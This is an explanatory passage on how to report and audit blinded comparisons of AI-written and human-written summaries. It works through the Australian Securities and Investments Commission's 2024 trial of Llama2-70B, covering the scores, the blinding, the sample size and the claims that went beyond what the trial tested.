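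*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* helps readers judge the risk of bias in medical question-answering studies. It asks researchers to describe their blinding and provide evidence that it worked, for example by asking evaluators whether they could identify the AI's answers. It also asks whether the team chose its outcomes in advance.

A pairwise comparison of summaries needs a few details of its own, such as how the team assigned the letters A and B. A full account would include the following:

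| Item | What to publish | What readers can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | All pairs, or a random sample if the records are confidential | Whether the human-written summaries were any good |
| Prompts | Full wording, model version, dates and number of outputs per document | Whether the team picked the best of several outputs |
| Allocation | How the team set the order, assigned reviewers and guarded the key | Whether position or a leak could have affected the result |
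| Calibration | Agreement before and after, and every change to the criteria | Whether training pushed reviewers towards the team's own taste |
| Guesses | The question, when reviewers answered it, and counts of right, wrong and unsure answers | How often reviewers recognised the author |
| Exclusions | Number, reason, and whether the decision came before unblinding | Whether the result depends on them |
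| Outcomes | Every planned question, including those that showed no difference | Whether the team chose the most flattering one |

The last row matters because a study with many outcomes will often produce a difference by luck. If a team measures seven unrelated qualities on which the authors are equally good, there is still a 30% chance that at least one difference will be statistically significant.

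### Auditing the Australian regulator's trial

In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, had Amazon Web Services (AWS) test whether an AI model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC's *Inquiry into the uptake of AI technologies in Australia* (2024), a paper for a Senate committee that May, describes the test briefly and gives no scores. Two senators asked for more information. Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* records that the committee received ASIC's answer on 5 July. The AWS report on the trial became public in September.

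The human-written summaries scored 61 points out of 75 (81%) and the AI-written ones 35 (47%), according to Information Age (2024). The news site Crikey ran the story under a headline that began "AI worse than humans in every way". An auditor has to check whether the trial's design could support that claim.

The model summarised five submissions to one inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to Crikey's story, which appears in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. But IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test* reports that an ASIC official told the Senate committee about "50-odd summaries". The larger number may include earlier rounds of testing. If so, a reader needs to know how the team chose the five submissions, and whether it had already used them to improve the prompts. Reusing them would have favoured the AI, though its summaries still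 lost to the human ones.

Ten ASIC employees of varying seniority wrote the human summaries for the trial. Crikey describes their prompts as similar to the model's, while Johnson (2024) calls them identical in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI*. The five assessors also worked for ASIC. They were the right people to judge whether ASIC could use the summaries, but they probably shared the human writers' ideas about what a good summary contains.

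The team tried several models and chose Meta's Llama2-70B, which it judged the most promising, to write the AI summaries. ASIC said the testers had only one week to optimise the model and its prompts, which probably hurt its performance.

Landymore's *Government Test Finds That AI Wildly Underperforms Compared to Human Employees* reports that the five assessors read the original submissions and then judged summaries labelled A and B. Nobody had told them that AI was involved. When they found out at the end, three said they had suspected it.

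The three made that claim with hindsight, and suspecting that a trial involves AI is different from knowing which summary it wrote. The team should have asked for a guess on each pair before revealing anything. Nobody can calculate a blinding index from only three of the five people. The model couldn't give page numbers, which was a real fault and may also have revealed which summaries it wrote.

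Prejudice is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. If each assessor accounted for a fifth of the marks, the three who had suspected AI would each have had to widen the gap by nearly nine points out of 15.

**The scores.** Wright (2024), in *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*, gives the marks for three of the five criteria, and subtraction gives the total for the other two:

| Criterion | Human-written | AI-written | Maximum |
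|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of ASIC, with context | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Coherence and consistency | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Recommendations on conflicts of interest | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Length and references to more regulation, combined | 26 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 35 | 75 |

Ten of the 26 points separating the human-written summaries from the AI-written ones come from the criterion on finding mentions of ASIC. AWS called finding such references in a long document a "notoriously hard task" for this kind of model. Without that criterion, the human-written summaries would still lead by 46 to 30 out of 60, though the two were close on coherence.

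A maximum of 15 per criterion over five submissions is three points per submission. That suggests each summary received a single mark on each criterion, perhaps from one assessor. If so, the trial couldn't measure agreement between assessors.

The human-written summaries won on all five submissions. If the human and AI summaries were equally good, one side would win all five about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold for significance. The size of the gap makes the result more convincing than the win count alone, but five documents from a single inquiry are a very small sample.

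In one case, the model listed recommendations from an attachment as if they were the submission's own, and the assessor noted that this "may cause misunderstanding". The assessors' comments, quoted in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at*, don't support the statement by ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, to the Senate committee that the AI's output "wasn't misleading", though he also called it "bland". Revealing which summaries the AI wrote makes it possible to trace such an error to the model, and removing attachments before the model reads the file might prevent it.

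The trial supports ASIC's decision not to use Llama2-70B in this way. It doesn't support Crikey's headline, and ASIC warned that the results applied to one model, certain prompts and one use, and "should not be extrapolated more widely". The model is now several generations out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. By February 2026, ASIC's *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* listed workplace productivity and summarising patterns in data among its uses of AI.

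Two other conclusions went beyond what the trial had tested. The assessors generally agreed that AI summaries could create more work, because someone would have to check them. That was a reasonable opinion after reading some poor summaries, but the five criteria didn't include time. ASIC also said the findings supported using AI to help staff, not to replace them. But the trial didn't assess how AI might help staff do their work, as the economist Emmanuelle Walkowiak told Information Age. To find out, ASIC would have needed a third set of summaries, written by staff who had the model's draft.
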